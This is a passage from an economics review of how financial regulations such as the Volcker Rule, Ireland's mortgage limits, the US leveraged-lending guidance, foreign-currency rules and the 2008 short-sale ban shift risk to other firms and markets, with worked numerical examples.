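This method assumes that the two groups would have moved alike without the rule. Nobody can observe the affected banks without the rule, so researchers usually check whether the groups moved together beforehand. The assumption is hard to defend after 2008, because the banks with big trading businesses had just been through a crisis and faced new capital rules and stress tests. *The effects of revenue diversification on financial stability*, a critical study of the Volcker Rule, adds that regulators took years to write the rule, so banks could react to hints long before any deadline. The method also misses any effect that all banks share, since γ absorbs it.

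### What the Volcker Rule forbids

Congress passed the Volcker rule in July 2010 as section 619 of the Dodd-Frank Act. It is named after Paul Volcker, who ran the Federal Reserve during the credit controls of 1980. The rule bars banks with insured deposits, and the companies that own them, from proprietary trading, which roughly means short-term trading with the bank's own money for its own profit. It also limits their stakes in hedge funds and private equity funds. Regulators agreed on the detailed text in December 2013, and the ban took full effect in July 2015.

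Americans for Financial Reform Education Fund (2018), a campaign group, describes the aim as restoring the barrier between publicly insured banking and speculative trading. To serve customers, banks may still underwrite new securities and make markets, meaning they stand ready to buy from customers who want to sell and sell to those who want to buy. They may also trade to hedge their own risks.

These exemptions make it hard to tell permitted trades from banned ones. Suppose an insurer wants to sell $20 million of a company's bonds and nobody else wants them today. A bank that buys them at 98 cents on the dollar, hoping to sell at 98.5 cents next week, is market-making. A trader at another bank thinks the same bonds are cheap and buys $20 million of them at 98 cents, also hoping to sell at 98.5 cents. Both banks hold the same bonds with the same risk, and they differ only in why they bought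 them. A dealer can also combine market-making with speculation by stocking more bonds than customers are likely to want because it expects the price to rise. Hedging raises a similar problem. A bank that has lent to airlines can reduce its risk by betting against airline shares, but a large enough bet becomes speculation.

Weyl and Posner's proposed agency would have to judge what people were likely to use a product for, whereas a Volcker examiner has to judge individual trading desks, which at least have records of customers and inventories. The Education Fund argued that if regulators kept undermining the rule, the country should return to the stricter Glass-Steagall division between commercial banks and trading firms, which would make most of these judgements unnecessary. Instead, Congress exempted most small banks in 2018, and regulators simplified the trading tests in 2019 and loosened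 the fund limits in 2020, though the basic ban remained.

### Smaller trading books and unchanged risk

In *Risk Targeting and Policy Illusions*, Keppo and Korte (2018) studied how US bank holding companies responded to the announcement of the rule. They used quarterly data from 2004 to 2013 and treated companies with large trading books and large non-bank investments as the most affected. These companies cut their trading books, relative to total assets, by 2.34 percent more than other banks did.

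*Risk Targeting and Policy Illusions* reports that the restricted banks made their asset returns riskier, which kept their overall risk near its old level. It also reports some evidence that they took more risk in trading and used trading less to hedge their lending.

The hedging result matters because a trading book can lower a bank's risk if it tends to make money when loans do badly. Suppose a bank's lending profit has a standard deviation of $10 million, its trading profit has one of $4 million, and the correlation between them is −0.2. The variance of total profit is 100 + 16 − 16 = 100, so its standard deviation is $10 million. Now suppose the bank halves the standard deviation of its trading profit to $2 million, but the remaining trades are worse hedges and the correlation moves to −0.1. The variance is then 100 + 4 − 4 = 100, so the bank's total risk is the same as before, even though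 its trading risk has halved.

In *Full compliance?*, a VoxEU article about their 2014 draft, Keppo and Korte report a change in this direction. The correlation between trading and banking returns fell at banks generally but rose significantly at the most affected ones. The evidence on trading risk itself is weaker. In their slides, Chung, Korte and colleagues (2015) reported no change in the volatility of trading returns, whereas the published abstract mentions some evidence of an increase. They also reported that the volatility of ordinary banking returns had fallen, so the risk had not simply moved from trading into lending.

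The same slides present a theoretical model in which a bank chooses its dividends, its trading and when to raise new capital to maximise its value to its owners. In this model, the rule raises the probability of default by 14 percent on average. This figure is calculated from the bank's modelled response, and the historical data do not show defaults rising by that amount.

Overall bank risk fell after 2010, according to VoxEU, and the affected banks did not improve more than the others. The data therefore don't show that big trading banks were as dangerous in 2013 as before the rule. The sample also ends before banks had to comply, so it covers the positions they gave up early, which may have been the ones they minded losing least. Volatility in calm quarters is a poor measure of the risk in trades that lose money mostly in a crash. If a bank's trading desk was taking that kind of risk, closing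 it could have made the bank safer without changing its z-score much for years.

Americans for Financial Reform (2015), a coalition of campaign groups, complained to regulators that trading levels had not fallen materially since the final rule of December 2013. That complaint is compatible with Keppo and Korte's results if the banks had made most of their cuts by then. The coalition also wanted regulators to publish much more about how they were applying the rule, because outsiders could not tell whether banks were following it.

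### Evidence that trading became safer

Economists with access to confidential trading records have reached a more favourable conclusion. *Banks as Regulated Traders* (Falato, Iercosan and Zikes, 2021) estimates how much banks' weekly trading profits moved with share prices, interest rates, credit conditions, currencies and commodities. US banks' trading profits depended heavily on the stock market before the rule, and the banks cut that exposure afterwards.

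The rule's reporting requirements took effect in stages, so some banks had to report on their trading before others. Falato and colleagues used this timing to make a comparison that relied less on the difference between trading banks and ordinary lenders. They also ran placebo tests, which look for an effect where the rule should not have produced one, and the results supported their interpretation.

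Before the rule, a 5 percent fall in the stock market would have cost the banks up to 1.5 percent of their tier 1 capital, which is mostly their owners' money, according to a stress-test calculation in the 2019 version. If losses grew in proportion, a 40 percent crash would have cost about 12 percent, a serious loss but one the banks as a group could have absorbed. The figures cover only trading, so an offsetting increase in risk elsewhere in the bank remains possible.

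The two studies can therefore both be right. Keppo and Korte looked at the whole bank before compliance was compulsory, while Falato and colleagues looked at the sources of trading profit over a period that included the rule's introduction. A bank that sold its shareholdings and took more risk in its lending would fit both results. Settling the matter would require estimating whole-bank risk with data from well after 2015, and separating the rule's effect from that of the capital requirements large banks faced at the same time.

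The Covid-19 crisis tested the trading desks more harshly. Modig, Inanoglu and Lynch (2025) examined trading revenue at the 21 largest US trading firms over 100 days centred on the crisis. The firms' profits looked like a middleman's, with more fees and commissions from heavier trading and a wider gap between buying and selling prices. The firms do not seem to have relied on bets on the direction of the market. Modig and colleagues see this as further evidence that the rule reduced exposure to shocks. The study is good evidence of what the desks did in 2020, but weaker evidence that the rule was the cause, because nobody knows how the same firms would have traded without it.

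Making trading desks safer may also have made banks worse at helping customers who needed to sell. Bao, O'Hara and Zhou (2018), in *The Volcker Rule and corporate bond market making in times of stress*, studied bonds after rating agencies downgraded them. A downgrade pushes many investors to sell at once. A dealer who buys from them may have to hold the bonds for some time, which can make the purchase look much like a proprietary bet.

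Downgraded bonds became less liquid after the rule, meaning they were harder to sell without moving the price. In their slides, Chung and colleagues used a common measure of illiquidity, which divides the size of a price change by the volume traded. If the price falls 2 percent when investors sell $10 million of a bond, and later falls 2 percent when they sell only $5 million, the bond has become twice as illiquid.

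Dealers under the Volcker Rule cut back their market-making in these bonds, including some dealers that were not constrained by the stress tests or by Basel III, the international capital and liquidity standards agreed after 2008. This makes it more likely that the Volcker Rule was responsible. Keppo and Korte's comparison would have benefited from the same check.

In a 2016 draft, Bao and colleagues wrote that dealers not covered by the rule had provided some extra liquidity. In the published abstract, they wrote that these dealers did not offset the lost activity. Both statements can be true if those dealers replaced only part of it.

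Americans for Financial Reform's *The Volcker Rule And Market Making In Times Of Stress* (2017) objects that critics had treated this cost as if it outweighed the benefit of lower risk, a benefit the study did not measure. The objection is fair, but the cost falls on the financial system as well as on bond investors, because forced sales at poor prices can spread losses to everyone who holds similar bonds. If a bank refuses to buy $20 million of bonds from an insurer and the bonds then fall by 5 percent, the insurer bears the $1 million loss instead of the bank.

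*The effects of revenue diversification on financial stability* also considers the financial system as a whole, and argues that the rule left banks less diversified and more alike. Banks with the same mix of business tend to get into trouble together. Comparing banks individually would miss this shared risk, even if each bank's own risk had fallen.

### Ireland's mortgage limits

The Irish central bank restricted mortgages in 2015 with a more recent disaster in mind. Irish household debt rose from 55 to 101 percent of national income between 2002 and 2007. House prices then collapsed, and the government rescued almost all the large domestic lenders. Patrick Honohan, the central bank's governor, wanted to prevent another loop in which easy credit raised house prices and higher prices led to more credit. He expected this to protect both banks and borrowers.

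The limits took effect on 9 February 2015. People buying a home to live in could borrow up to 3.5 times their income. People who had bought before could borrow up to 80 percent of the property's value, and landlords up to 70 percent. First-time buyers could borrow up to 90 percent of the first €220,000 of the property's value and 80 percent of anything above that. Banks could exceed the limits on a fixed share of new lending, such as 20 percent for the income limit.

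The property limit allows a first-time buyer of a €300,000 house to borrow up to €262,000. But the buyer needs an income of about €75,000 to borrow that much. Someone earning €60,000 can borrow only €210,000 and has to find the other €90,000.

*The Anatomy of the Transmission of Macroprudential Policies* (Acharya, Bergant and colleagues, 2021) followed individual loans at Ireland's five largest lenders, which made more than 90 percent of domestic mortgages. Irish banks keep nearly all their mortgages instead of selling them to investors, so their records show most of what happened to their mortgage risk.

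In the year to September 2014, 43 percent of new mortgage lending by value would have broken the limits. After the limits took effect, loans that broke them became much rarer, but loans within them increased by enough that new mortgage lending kept growing.

Acharya and colleagues sorted borrowers by county and income, and measured how far each group had been from the limits before they were introduced. After February 2015, lending levelled off for groups close to the limits, mostly people on lower incomes or in and around cities, but kept growing for richer and more rural borrowers. A group one standard deviation further from the income limit received 10.4 percent more credit than before, relative to other groups. The increase came from larger loans, since the number of loans did not change significantly. The limit on property value affected more of the market, but the income limit accounted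 for most of the shift in lending between groups.

House prices were rising by about 14 percent a year when the central bank announced the limits, and growth then settled below 10 percent. In the fastest-rising markets, growth fell from over 20 percent to around 4 percent. Elsewhere it stayed about the same.

It is difficult to say how much of the slowdown came from the limits. Price growth stopped accelerating in October 2014, when the central bank first published the idea, four months before it restricted any loans. In surveys, households said they expected lower prices mainly because of the coming limits, so the announcement may have caused some of the slowdown. But people also learned from it that officials were worried about housing. The government adopted eight other housing policies between October 2013 and October 2016, though most were meant to help people buy.

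Acharya and colleagues also estimate that, before the policy, the feedback between credit and prices accounted for 94 percent of the relation between lending and distance from the limits, and 23 percent afterwards. The first figure may be too high because it comes from comparing total mortgage lending across counties. The counties closest to the limits had more residents, so they would have had more lending anyway. The evidence for a slowdown in the hottest markets is more reliable.

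Estimates from other countries vary a lot. Acharya and colleagues cite research that found similar limits cut Korean house-price growth by half a percentage point a month, and other research that found Israeli limits lowered prices across the whole market by only 0.6 percent. In Singapore, a limit on loans relative to property value led to more loans that were large relative to income. Ireland limited both ratios, which prevented that substitution.

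### What the banks did with the freed capital

Acharya and colleagues then looked at assets the limits did not cover. They counted a bank as more exposed if it had an unusually large share of the branches in the hottest housing markets. After the limits arrived, the more exposed banks bought more high-yield securities than the others and sold fewer. They also lent more to companies and charged them lower interest rates. A bank one standard deviation more exposed increased its company lending by an extra 6.3 percentage points, and its lending to the riskiest companies that had not defaulted by an extra 10.3 points.

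The changes also appear in the banks' balance sheets. The figures below show how each group divided its Irish mortgages, company loans and securities at the end of each year. The last column is the change at the more affected banks minus the change at the less affected ones.

| Share of the three assets (%) | More affected, 2014 | More affected, 2015 | Less affected, 2014 | Less affected, 2015 | Difference in changes (points) |
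|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mortgages | 49.5 | 45.6 | 37.2 | 37.9 | −4.6 |
| Company loans | 19.7 | 21.7 | 39.5 | 40.2 | +1.3 |
| Securities | 30.8 | 32.7 | 23.3 | 21.9 | +3.3 |

The more affected banks moved about 4 percent of these assets out of mortgages and split it almost evenly between company loans and securities. Compared with the changes at the other banks, though, most of the shift was into securities. The company loans also became riskier, and their share of the affected banks' risk-weighted assets, a total that counts riskier assets more heavily, rose from 29 to 36 percent.

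Irish banks had a reason to do this even if they did not want to gamble. About a quarter of their outstanding loans were in trouble, and they were adjusting to stricter capital rules, so they had been turning away loans they expected to be profitable. Suppose a mortgage that breaks the new limit would have tied up €10,000 of capital. The bank can now use that capital to support a company loan it had previously refused. If this explanation is right, a limit should displace less risk at a bank with plenty of capital, because that bank would already have made the company loan.

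Share prices fit the same account. In the three months before the limits, a 1 percent rise in Irish property shares went with a rise of about 1.3 percent in bank shares, after allowing for other companies' shares and government bonds. In the three months after them, the figure was about 0.2 percent, and bank shares began to move with those of other companies. The banks can't have replaced many loans in three months, so investors were probably responding to changes they expected in the banks' lending.

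However, the mortgage records come from only five banks. The study has thousands of observations of loans and securities, but if something else made the banks with many city branches take more risk in 2015, that could look like an effect of the limits. In their stricter tests on securities, Acharya and colleagues control for changes in each bank's overall behaviour, but not for changes in its preference for risky securities in particular.

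### Why people can read the Irish results both ways

Earlier drafts of the study emphasized different aims and results. In 2017 Acharya and colleagues described the policy as an attempt at "limiting bank risk-taking in residential real estate", and their abstract led with banks taking more risk. In 2018 they gave the aims as limiting household debt and preserving financial stability, and led with the shift in mortgages and the slowdown in house prices. The 2021 version reports both sets of results.

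Which result to emphasize depends on what the limits were for. Landvoigt (2018), in a conference discussion of the study, said that such limits should reduce speculative buying, lower banks' exposure to risk and prevent another boom and bust. There is fairly good evidence that the Irish limits cooled the hottest markets, but it is much less clear that they made the banks safer.

None of the Irish tests measures a bank's total risk, as a z-score is meant to. A bank that replaces city mortgages with risky company loans may still be safer if the two are unlikely to fail together, and the new mortgages were smaller relative to income and property value. But records of earlier loans suggested that richer and more rural borrowers were more likely to default. Acharya and colleagues reasonably think the extra risk outside mortgages worked against the goal of a safer system, but they did not estimate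 whether it cancelled the benefit.

The limits also hurt people who wanted to buy homes. Between surveys in 2013 and 2018, home ownership among households under 35 fell by about 20 percent, and the share of savers who said they were saving for a home rose from 8.7 to 16.7 percent. The surveys are too far apart to attribute much of this to the limits. Someone who cares about access to housing could still count the harm to buyers against the policy, even if the banks became safer.

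### When risk leaves the bank

Comparing banks can also exaggerate how much a rule reduces an activity. Suppose two groups of banks each hold $100 billion of a product. A rule makes the affected group cut its holding to $90 billion, and the unaffected group buys $4 billion of what the affected group sold. The difference-in-differences estimate is a cut of $14 billion, but the two groups together have cut only $6 billion, because the estimate adds the unaffected group's purchases to the affected group's cut instead of subtracting them.

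If the buyer isn't a bank, the purchase doesn't appear in the data. Keppo and Korte noticed that hedge fund assets rose while banks cut their trading books. Hedge funds could have grown for other reasons, so this does not show that they took over the banks' positions. Even if they did, the danger to banks would depend on how much the funds had borrowed from those banks, as in the earlier example of the fund that bought the barred mortgage securities.

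In Ireland, the company-loan records identify a borrower consistently within one bank but not across banks. When an exposed bank reports a new loan to a risky company, these records don't show whether the company is taking on new debt or has moved its old debt from another bank. New debt adds to risky lending in the country, whereas moved debt makes the exposed bank riskier and the other bank safer, and may not change the total. The same problem applies to high-yield securities, because any that were not newly issued had previously been held by someone else.

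## Studies that follow the restricted risk to other firms and markets

The Irish records couldn't show whether a company's new loan from one bank had replaced an old loan from another. A loan register can show this if it identifies each borrower the same way at every lender. Suppose a company owes $60 million to a bank and $40 million to an investment fund. After a rule on banks takes effect, it owes $30 million to the bank and $60 million to the fund. The fund appears to have replaced $20 million of the $30 million that the bank withdrew, which is leakage of 67 percent.

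That figure is right only if the debts would otherwise have stayed the same. Write R for the restricted activity and U for the activity that the rule doesn't cover. Leakage is then

$$\text{leakage}=\frac{U_{\text{with rule}}-U_{\text{without rule}}}{R_{\text{without rule}}-R_{\text{with rule}}}$$

If the fund was expanding and would have lent the company $50 million anyway, the rule caused only $10 million of its lending, and leakage was 33 percent. Researchers therefore have to estimate how much each lender would have lent without the rule. One way is to compare how two lenders treated the same borrower, so that changes in how much the borrower wanted to borrow don't distort the estimate.

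Credit registers mostly cover loans. Records of bond issues list the issuer, currency, amount and date, so they can show when a company turns from banks to investors. They usually don't show who holds the bonds later. With broader national statistics, researchers can subtract bank credit from total credit to get a country's nonbank credit, including bonds, but they can't tell whether a particular borrower switched from banks to other sources.

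### The US guidance on leveraged loans

In March 2013 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC told banks to be more careful with leveraged loans, which go to companies that already have a lot of debt relative to their earnings. Private equity firms use many of these loans to pay for takeovers. The guidance said that debt of more than six times a company's yearly earnings, before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation, would raise concerns in most industries. If a loan left a company earning $100 million with more than $600 million of debt, a bank making that loan could expect questions from an examiner. An investment fund could make the same loan without such questions, because the guidance applied only to lenders that the three agencies supervised.

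Kim, Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Macroprudential policy and the revolving door of risk*, found that the leveraged lending guidance mainly affected large, closely supervised banks. These banks cut back only after the agencies clarified what they wanted by publishing answers to frequently asked questions in November 2014. Leveraged lending then moved towards nonbanks.

The delay is useful evidence that the guidance caused the change. Low interest rates had been pushing investors into risky loans for years, and capital rules had been tightening since the crisis, so neither explains well why closely supervised banks in particular pulled back after regulators published a list of answers about the guidance. Oil prices collapsed in late 2014, hurting many indebted energy companies, but that should have worried every kind of lender.

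Kim and colleagues found that nonbanks borrowed more from banks after the guidance, possibly to fund their new leveraged loans. Some of the risk may therefore have returned to the banks in the form of loans to nonbanks. The study did not find that nonbanks lent on laxer terms than banks.

People often judge this kind of leakage by market shares, which can mislead. Suppose banks make $300 billion of leveraged loans a year and nonbanks make $200 billion. If banks cut their lending to $250 billion and nonbanks keep theirs the same, the nonbank share still rises from 40 to 44 percent, although nothing has leaked. If nonbanks instead add $30 billion, they replace 60 percent of the lending that banks cut, but their share is only four points higher, at 48 percent.

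Shares also tend to overstate how much risk the banks gave up. A bank that arranges a $700 million loan might keep $50 million of it and sell the rest to funds within weeks. If a nonbank arranges the next such loan, the bank loses the fees on $700 million but avoids only $50 million of lasting exposure. It also avoids the risk of holding the whole loan if markets fall before it can sell.

### The withdrawal of the guidance

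The OCC and the FDIC withdrew the guidance and the 2014 answers on 5 December 2025 (OCC 2025). According to Orrick's *OCC and FDIC rescind old guidance and provide eight lending points* (2025), the agencies called the documents overly restrictive and said the guidance had helped reduce banks' share of leveraged lending and increase lending by nonbanks that no regulator oversees.

Mayer Brown's *Leveraged Lending Guidance Withdrawn by OCC and FDIC* (2025) reports that members of the House Financial Services Committee had asked for the withdrawal a month earlier. They thought the guidance had made bank credit harder to get and was ineffective at managing the risks of the most indebted borrowers. They also objected on legal grounds that the agencies had never submitted the guidance to Congress, and that examiners kept enforcing it even after the Government Accountability Office, which audits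 the government for Congress, determined that it counted as a rule.

Banks still have to manage leveraged loans under general principles of safe lending. OCC's *Leveraged Lending* (2025), a notice to the banks the agency supervises, said that examiners would keep reviewing how banks approve and rate these loans and how much they set aside for losses. Withdrawing the guidance resembles the change in 1998, when regulators replaced a numerical test for mortgage derivatives with risk management across the whole institution. White & Case's *Comptroller of the Currency and FDIC withdraw from Interagency Leveraged Lending Guidance* noted that the Federal Reserve had not yet rescinded its copy of the guidance.

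A fall in banks' market share is bad for banks, but it doesn't show that the guidance failed as a safety measure. It failed only if the loans do about as much damage elsewhere as they would have done at the banks. The agencies did not publish an estimate of this difference in damage when they withdrew the guidance.

The withdrawal may give researchers a second natural experiment. If the guidance drove loans to nonbanks, banks supervised by the OCC and the FDIC should regain more of those loans than banks still following the Federal Reserve's copy. The shift back could be small even if the guidance had a large effect at first, because credit funds have spent a decade building relationships with private equity firms. Money market funds similarly kept growing after the deposit ceilings that had helped them ended.

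### When the risk leaves insured banks

Many of the nonbanks that make these loans are private credit funds, which lend to companies without a bank arranging the loan. They raise money from pension funds, insurers and wealthy people, who usually can't withdraw it at short notice. If a loan goes bad, these investors lose first and no deposit insurer has to pay. This protects the financial system as long as the investors' money in the fund can cover the loss. Most funds also borrow from banks, and the protection weakens as they borrow more.

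Suppose a bank sells $100 million of company loans to a fund and lends the fund part of the purchase price, with the whole portfolio as collateral.

| Who holds the $100 million of loans | Bank's loss if the loans lose 10% | Bank's loss if the loans lose 30% |
|---|---|---|
| The bank | $10 million | $30 million |
| A fund with $40 million from investors and $60 million from the bank | 0 | 0 |
| A fund with $20 million from investors and $80 million from the bank | 0 | $10 million |
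| A fund with $5 million from investors and $95 million from the bank | $5 million | $25 million |

The companies lose the same amount in every row. Moving the loans to a fund protects the bank almost completely if the fund is well funded, but hardly at all if it is thinly funded. A study that counts only loans would find 100 percent leakage for all three funds.

US law lets business development companies, a common type of private credit fund, borrow up to $2 for each $1 of their investors' money. The loans made by a fund at that limit could lose a third of their value before its lenders lost anything, if those lenders had a claim on everything the fund owned. Private funds sold only to institutions have no such legal limit, but the banks that lend to them usually set their own.

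*Bank Lending to Private Credit*, by Federal Reserve economists Berrospide, Cai and colleagues (2025), uses confidential reports from large US banks to measure their commitments to private credit vehicles. These grew from about $8 billion in early 2013 to about $95 billion at the end of 2024, which is still small beside the more than $2 trillion of equity in the US banking system. The growth can't all be due to the guidance, because investors were putting more money into private credit for other reasons. The total also omits indirect links, such as when a bank lends to a credit fund and to an insurer that invests in that fund.

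These loans can also strain banks without causing them losses. A commitment is a promise to lend on demand, and funds are most likely to want the cash when markets are in trouble and banks would rather keep it. If ten funds each draw $2 billion in the same week, the banks must supply $20 billion, even if every fund is solvent.

How a nonbank raises its money matters as much as how much it borrows. In US loan records from the 2008 crisis, loans from nonbanks with fragile funding were less likely to be renewed, and their prices swung more. Unlike a pension fund that can wait ten years, a fund that finances ten-year loans with 30-day borrowing might have to sell in a panic.

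The leveraged lending guidance probably reduced the direct risk at the large banks it affected. Whether it made the system safer depends on how the new lenders funded themselves, and there is still much less evidence on that than on who made the loans.

### Limits on foreign-currency borrowing

A Mexican company that borrows $10 million when a dollar costs 15 pesos owes 150 million pesos. If the dollar rises to 20 pesos, the company owes 200 million. An exporter paid in dollars can manage this, but a company with only peso income may default, and its bank may fail too. Companies accept the risk because dollar loans usually carry lower interest rates than loans in their own currency.

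Many countries therefore restrict banks' foreign-currency business. The rules can apply to the money banks raise, for instance by requiring extra reserves against dollar deposits, or to the money banks lend. In *Macroprudential FX regulations*, Ahnert, Forbes and colleagues (2021) examined whether such rules lower the risk or just move it elsewhere. FX stands for foreign exchange, and macroprudential rules aim to protect the financial system as a whole.

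The study begins with a model in which banks can pay to screen companies and so tell productive ones from unproductive ones, while bond investors can't. When the local currency falls, unproductive companies default and their banks fail with them. A rule that makes foreign-currency lending more expensive leads banks to drop these companies, which then borrow some of the money from investors instead. Fewer banks fail, but some money goes to worse companies than before because investors lend without screening. Overall, welfare can rise or fall.

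The 2018 version of *Macroprudential FX regulations* tested this with data on rules in 48 countries from 1995 to 2014. After a country tightened its rules, banks' foreign-currency borrowing from abroad fell by about a third, or 0.5 to 0.7 percent of national income. Companies responded by increasing their foreign-currency debt issuance by about 10 percent of the sample's median yearly amount. Rules on the money that banks raise had larger effects than rules on the money they lend.

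Ahnert and colleagues combined these estimates and calculated that 10 to 16 percent of the exposure moves from banks to other parts of the economy. In a country with a national income of $1 trillion, banks would borrow $5–7 billion less abroad in foreign currency. If 10 to 16 percent of that fall, or roughly $0.5–1.1 billion, reappeared elsewhere, total foreign-currency borrowing would still drop by at least $4 billion.

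This is far below the 74 percent found for US mortgages, probably in part because foreign investors buy bonds only from fairly large, well-known companies, whereas a household turned down by a bank can easily apply to another mortgage lender. The estimate may also be too low, because companies can borrow dollars from a foreign parent or take on currency risk through derivatives, and neither appears in records of bond issues.

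The countries also didn't choose at random when to tighten their rules. The study would understate the rules' effect if countries tightened during a boom in foreign-currency borrowing that would otherwise have continued, and overstate it if the boom was about to end anyway. Ahnert and colleagues tried several corrections for this and got similar results.

Ahnert and colleagues also found that banks became noticeably less sensitive to currency movements after the rules tightened. The rules had less effect on the sensitivity of companies and the wider economy. If only 10 to 16 percent of the exposure moved, this is surprising, because most of the foreign-currency borrowing that the banks gave up seems to have disappeared.

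The amount of debt that moves may understate the risk that moves with it. If 13 percent of the borrowing moves, and each moved dollar loses three times as much in a currency crisis because investors are worse than banks at choosing borrowers, then the moved debt carries expected losses equal to 39 percent of the original total. Alternatively, companies may already have had so much foreign-currency debt that restricting banks could make only a small difference to them. It is hard to distinguish between these explanations using the published results.

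Ahnert and colleagues compare the rules to a snowplough, which makes the road safer but leaves some of the snow across people's driveways. The comparison works if the banks are the road, because a failed bank can stop payments and cut off credit to healthy companies, while a bondholder who loses money usually just becomes poorer. But if many companies default on their bonds at once, they also lay off workers and stop paying suppliers, and some of those workers and suppliers owe money to the banks that the rules were meant to protect.

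### Bank rules and nonbank credit across countries

Cizel, Frost and colleagues (2019), in *Effective Macroprudential Policy*, asked whether nonbank credit grows after countries tighten bank rules in general, not only currency rules. They used two global datasets of such measures. They removed the long-run trend from each country's credit and looked at what happened around the date of a new measure. They also used panel regressions, which compare many countries over many years, and propensity score matching.

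Propensity score matching addresses the problem that countries tighten rules when credit is growing fast. Researchers first estimate each country's chance of adopting a measure from what was known beforehand, such as its recent credit growth. They then compare countries that adopted a measure with countries that had a similar chance but did not adopt one. For example, they would compare a country that tightened when its estimated chance was 40 percent with one that had the same chance and did not tighten. The method can't correct for factors left out of the estimate. If governments acted on private warnings from supervisors, the matched countries may not have been alike.

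Cizel and colleagues found that bank credit fell after the measures and that nonbank credit offset part of the fall. The substitution seemed stronger where the rules were binding and where nonbank credit markets were well developed. Borrowers have no reason to leave their banks if no bank has reached the limit, and they have few other places to borrow in a country with hardly any bond market.

The 2016 working paper by Cizel and colleagues made the stronger claim that quantity restrictions, such as caps on loans relative to house values, were particularly good at reducing bank credit and also caused the most substitution. Measures that work more like prices, such as capital requirements, raise the cost of lending without forbidding any loan. The title of the 2019 version still refers to price and quantity measures, but its abstract doesn't repeat the claim, so it is best treated as a possibility.

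Even if the claim is right, quantity limits may not leak more in the sense that matters for choosing a rule, which is the share of the cut in bank credit that nonbanks replace. Suppose a capital requirement cuts bank credit by $10 billion and nonbanks add $3 billion, while a cap on loans cuts bank credit by $30 billion and nonbanks add $9 billion. The cap causes three times as much substitution, but leakage is 30 percent in both cases. A regulator who wanted to cut total credit by $21 billion could use the cap as it is or a much tighter capital requirement.

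Quantity limits might still leak more. A borrower whose bank charges an extra quarter of a percentage point may not bother to look for another lender, but one whose bank refuses the loan has to find another lender or give up, and those who most want the loan will search hardest. However, a cap on a narrow kind of loan may affect people who already had few alternatives. Ireland's caps mostly affected borrowers with little savings relative to house prices, and a nonbank lender might also have turned them down.

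Cross-country figures also count very different kinds of nonbank credit equally as substitution for bank loans. A large manufacturer that replaces a bank loan with a 20-year bond sold to insurers has probably made the system safer, while a property developer that turns to a finance company funded by overnight loans has probably made it more dangerous.

### The 2008 ban on short selling

A short seller borrows a share and sells it, hoping to profit by buying it back for less before returning it. In September 2008, days after Lehman Brothers failed, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) feared that short sellers were driving down the shares of banks and frightening their creditors. It banned short sales of 797 financial stocks from 19 September and later extended the list to nearly a thousand. The ban ended on 8 October, after 14 trading days.

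If traders can always find a substitute, they should have widely evaded this ban. The financial system was in crisis, so people had strong reasons to bet against banks, and many of the stocks had actively traded options. Put-call parity, the relation that lets a firm rebuild a banned position from permitted ones, shows exactly how to replicate a short sale by buying a put option and selling a call option with the same strike price and expiration date.

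Boehmer, Jones and Zhang (2013), in *Shackling Short Sellers*, found that short selling of the larger banned stocks fell by about 77 percent. Some continued because the SEC exempted market makers. Grundy, Lim and Verwijmeren (2012), in *Do option markets undo restrictions on short sales?*, examined whether short selling had moved to the options market. Options on the banned stocks traded less than options on comparable stocks outside the ban, so by this measure leakage into options was zero or negative.

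*Regulatory Uncertainty and Market Liquidity* (Battalio and Schultz, 2011) reports that during the 2008 short-sale ban, the gap between the buying and selling prices of options on the affected stocks widened sharply, and the price at which a trader could sell a share through options fell well below the price of the share itself.

Suppose the share trades at $50, but a put and a call together let a trader sell it at only $49, and the wider gap between buying and selling prices costs another 50 cents. An ordinary short seller would make money from any fall below $50, but a trader using options needs the share to fall below $48.50. The difference works like a 3 percent tax on the bet. A trader who expects the bank to collapse will still make the bet, but one who thinks the share is only a dollar too expensive won't.

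The substitute became so expensive because it relied on the banned activity. A dealer who sells a put loses money if the share falls, and normally hedges that risk by selling the share short. The SEC's first order exempted options dealers for only a day. The SEC then extended the exemption but barred dealers from selling short if they knew the customer was using the trade to increase a bet against the stock. The rule therefore depended partly on the customer's exposure. Battalio and Schultz found similar price gaps in stocks that were simply hard to borrow, which suggests that the cost of hedging mattered more than confusion about the rules. In Dávila and Walther's terms, short sales and bearish options were partly complements, so restricting one also reduced the other.

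The ban was also sudden and lasted less than three weeks, while Kane expected knowledge of avoidance methods to spread over years. A fund that needed a month to get its investors' permission to trade options could not have done so before the ban ended. The result is therefore weak evidence about what a permanent ban would do.

Some traders did find a way around the ban. In a later study, Karmaziene and Sokolovski found that short sales of exchange-traded funds rose during the ban, which research on options alone would have missed. An exchange-traded fund holds a basket of shares and trades like a single share, and most of these funds were not on the SEC's list. Betting against one is a crude substitute for betting against banks directly. If banks make up 15 percent of a fund, a trader has to sell short about $6.7 million of it to bet $1 million against banks, and also ends up betting about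 $5.7 million against other companies. The trader can remove the extra bet by buying the other companies' shares, but this adds to the cost.

The ban did not clearly achieve its aim, even though little short selling moved into options. Bank shares rose when the SEC announced it, but the Treasury was announcing a plan to buy troubled assets from banks at the same time. Boehmer and colleagues separated the effects of the two announcements by looking at stocks added to the ban list later, which showed no similar rise. The banned stocks became more expensive to trade and their prices more volatile within the day, except for those of the smallest companies. Beber and Pagano (2013), in *Short-Selling Bans Around the World*, compared 30 countries and found that the bans made shares harder to trade and failed to support prices, except possibly for US financial stocks.

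The SEC had restricted bets that bank shares would fall, but the mortgage losses and loss of short-term funding that prompted those bets continued. Christopher Cox, the SEC's chairman, told Reuters at the end of 2008 that the ban's costs appeared to outweigh its benefits.

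## Evidence on capital, transparency and institution-wide rules

The 2008 short-selling ban left the banks with the same mortgage losses and the same shortage of capital. Most critics of product rules would rather address such problems directly, by making firms hold more capital, disclose more or accept closer supervision. But firms can also profit from getting around those rules, so the same three tests apply. For a capital requirement, it is easy to check whether the bank's reported ratio has risen, but harder to find out whether the bank has become less likely to fail or whether the financial system has become safer.

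### How risk weights work

International capital rules began in 1988 with an agreement by the Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors. A bank needed capital equal to 8 percent of its risk-weighted assets. To calculate these, the bank multiplied the value of each asset by a percentage, or weight, that was supposed to reflect its risk, and added up the results. The weight was 100 percent for company loans, 50 percent for home mortgages and zero for rich countries' government bonds. From 2002, US regulators gave privately issued mortgage securities with a triple-A rating a weight of 20 percent.

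| $100 million of | Risk weight | Capital needed | Fall in value that uses up the capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company loans | 100% | $8 million | 8% |
| Home mortgages | 50% | $4 million | 4% |
| Triple-A mortgage securities | 20% | $1.6 million | 1.6% |
| Rich-country government bonds | 0% | 0 | Any fall |

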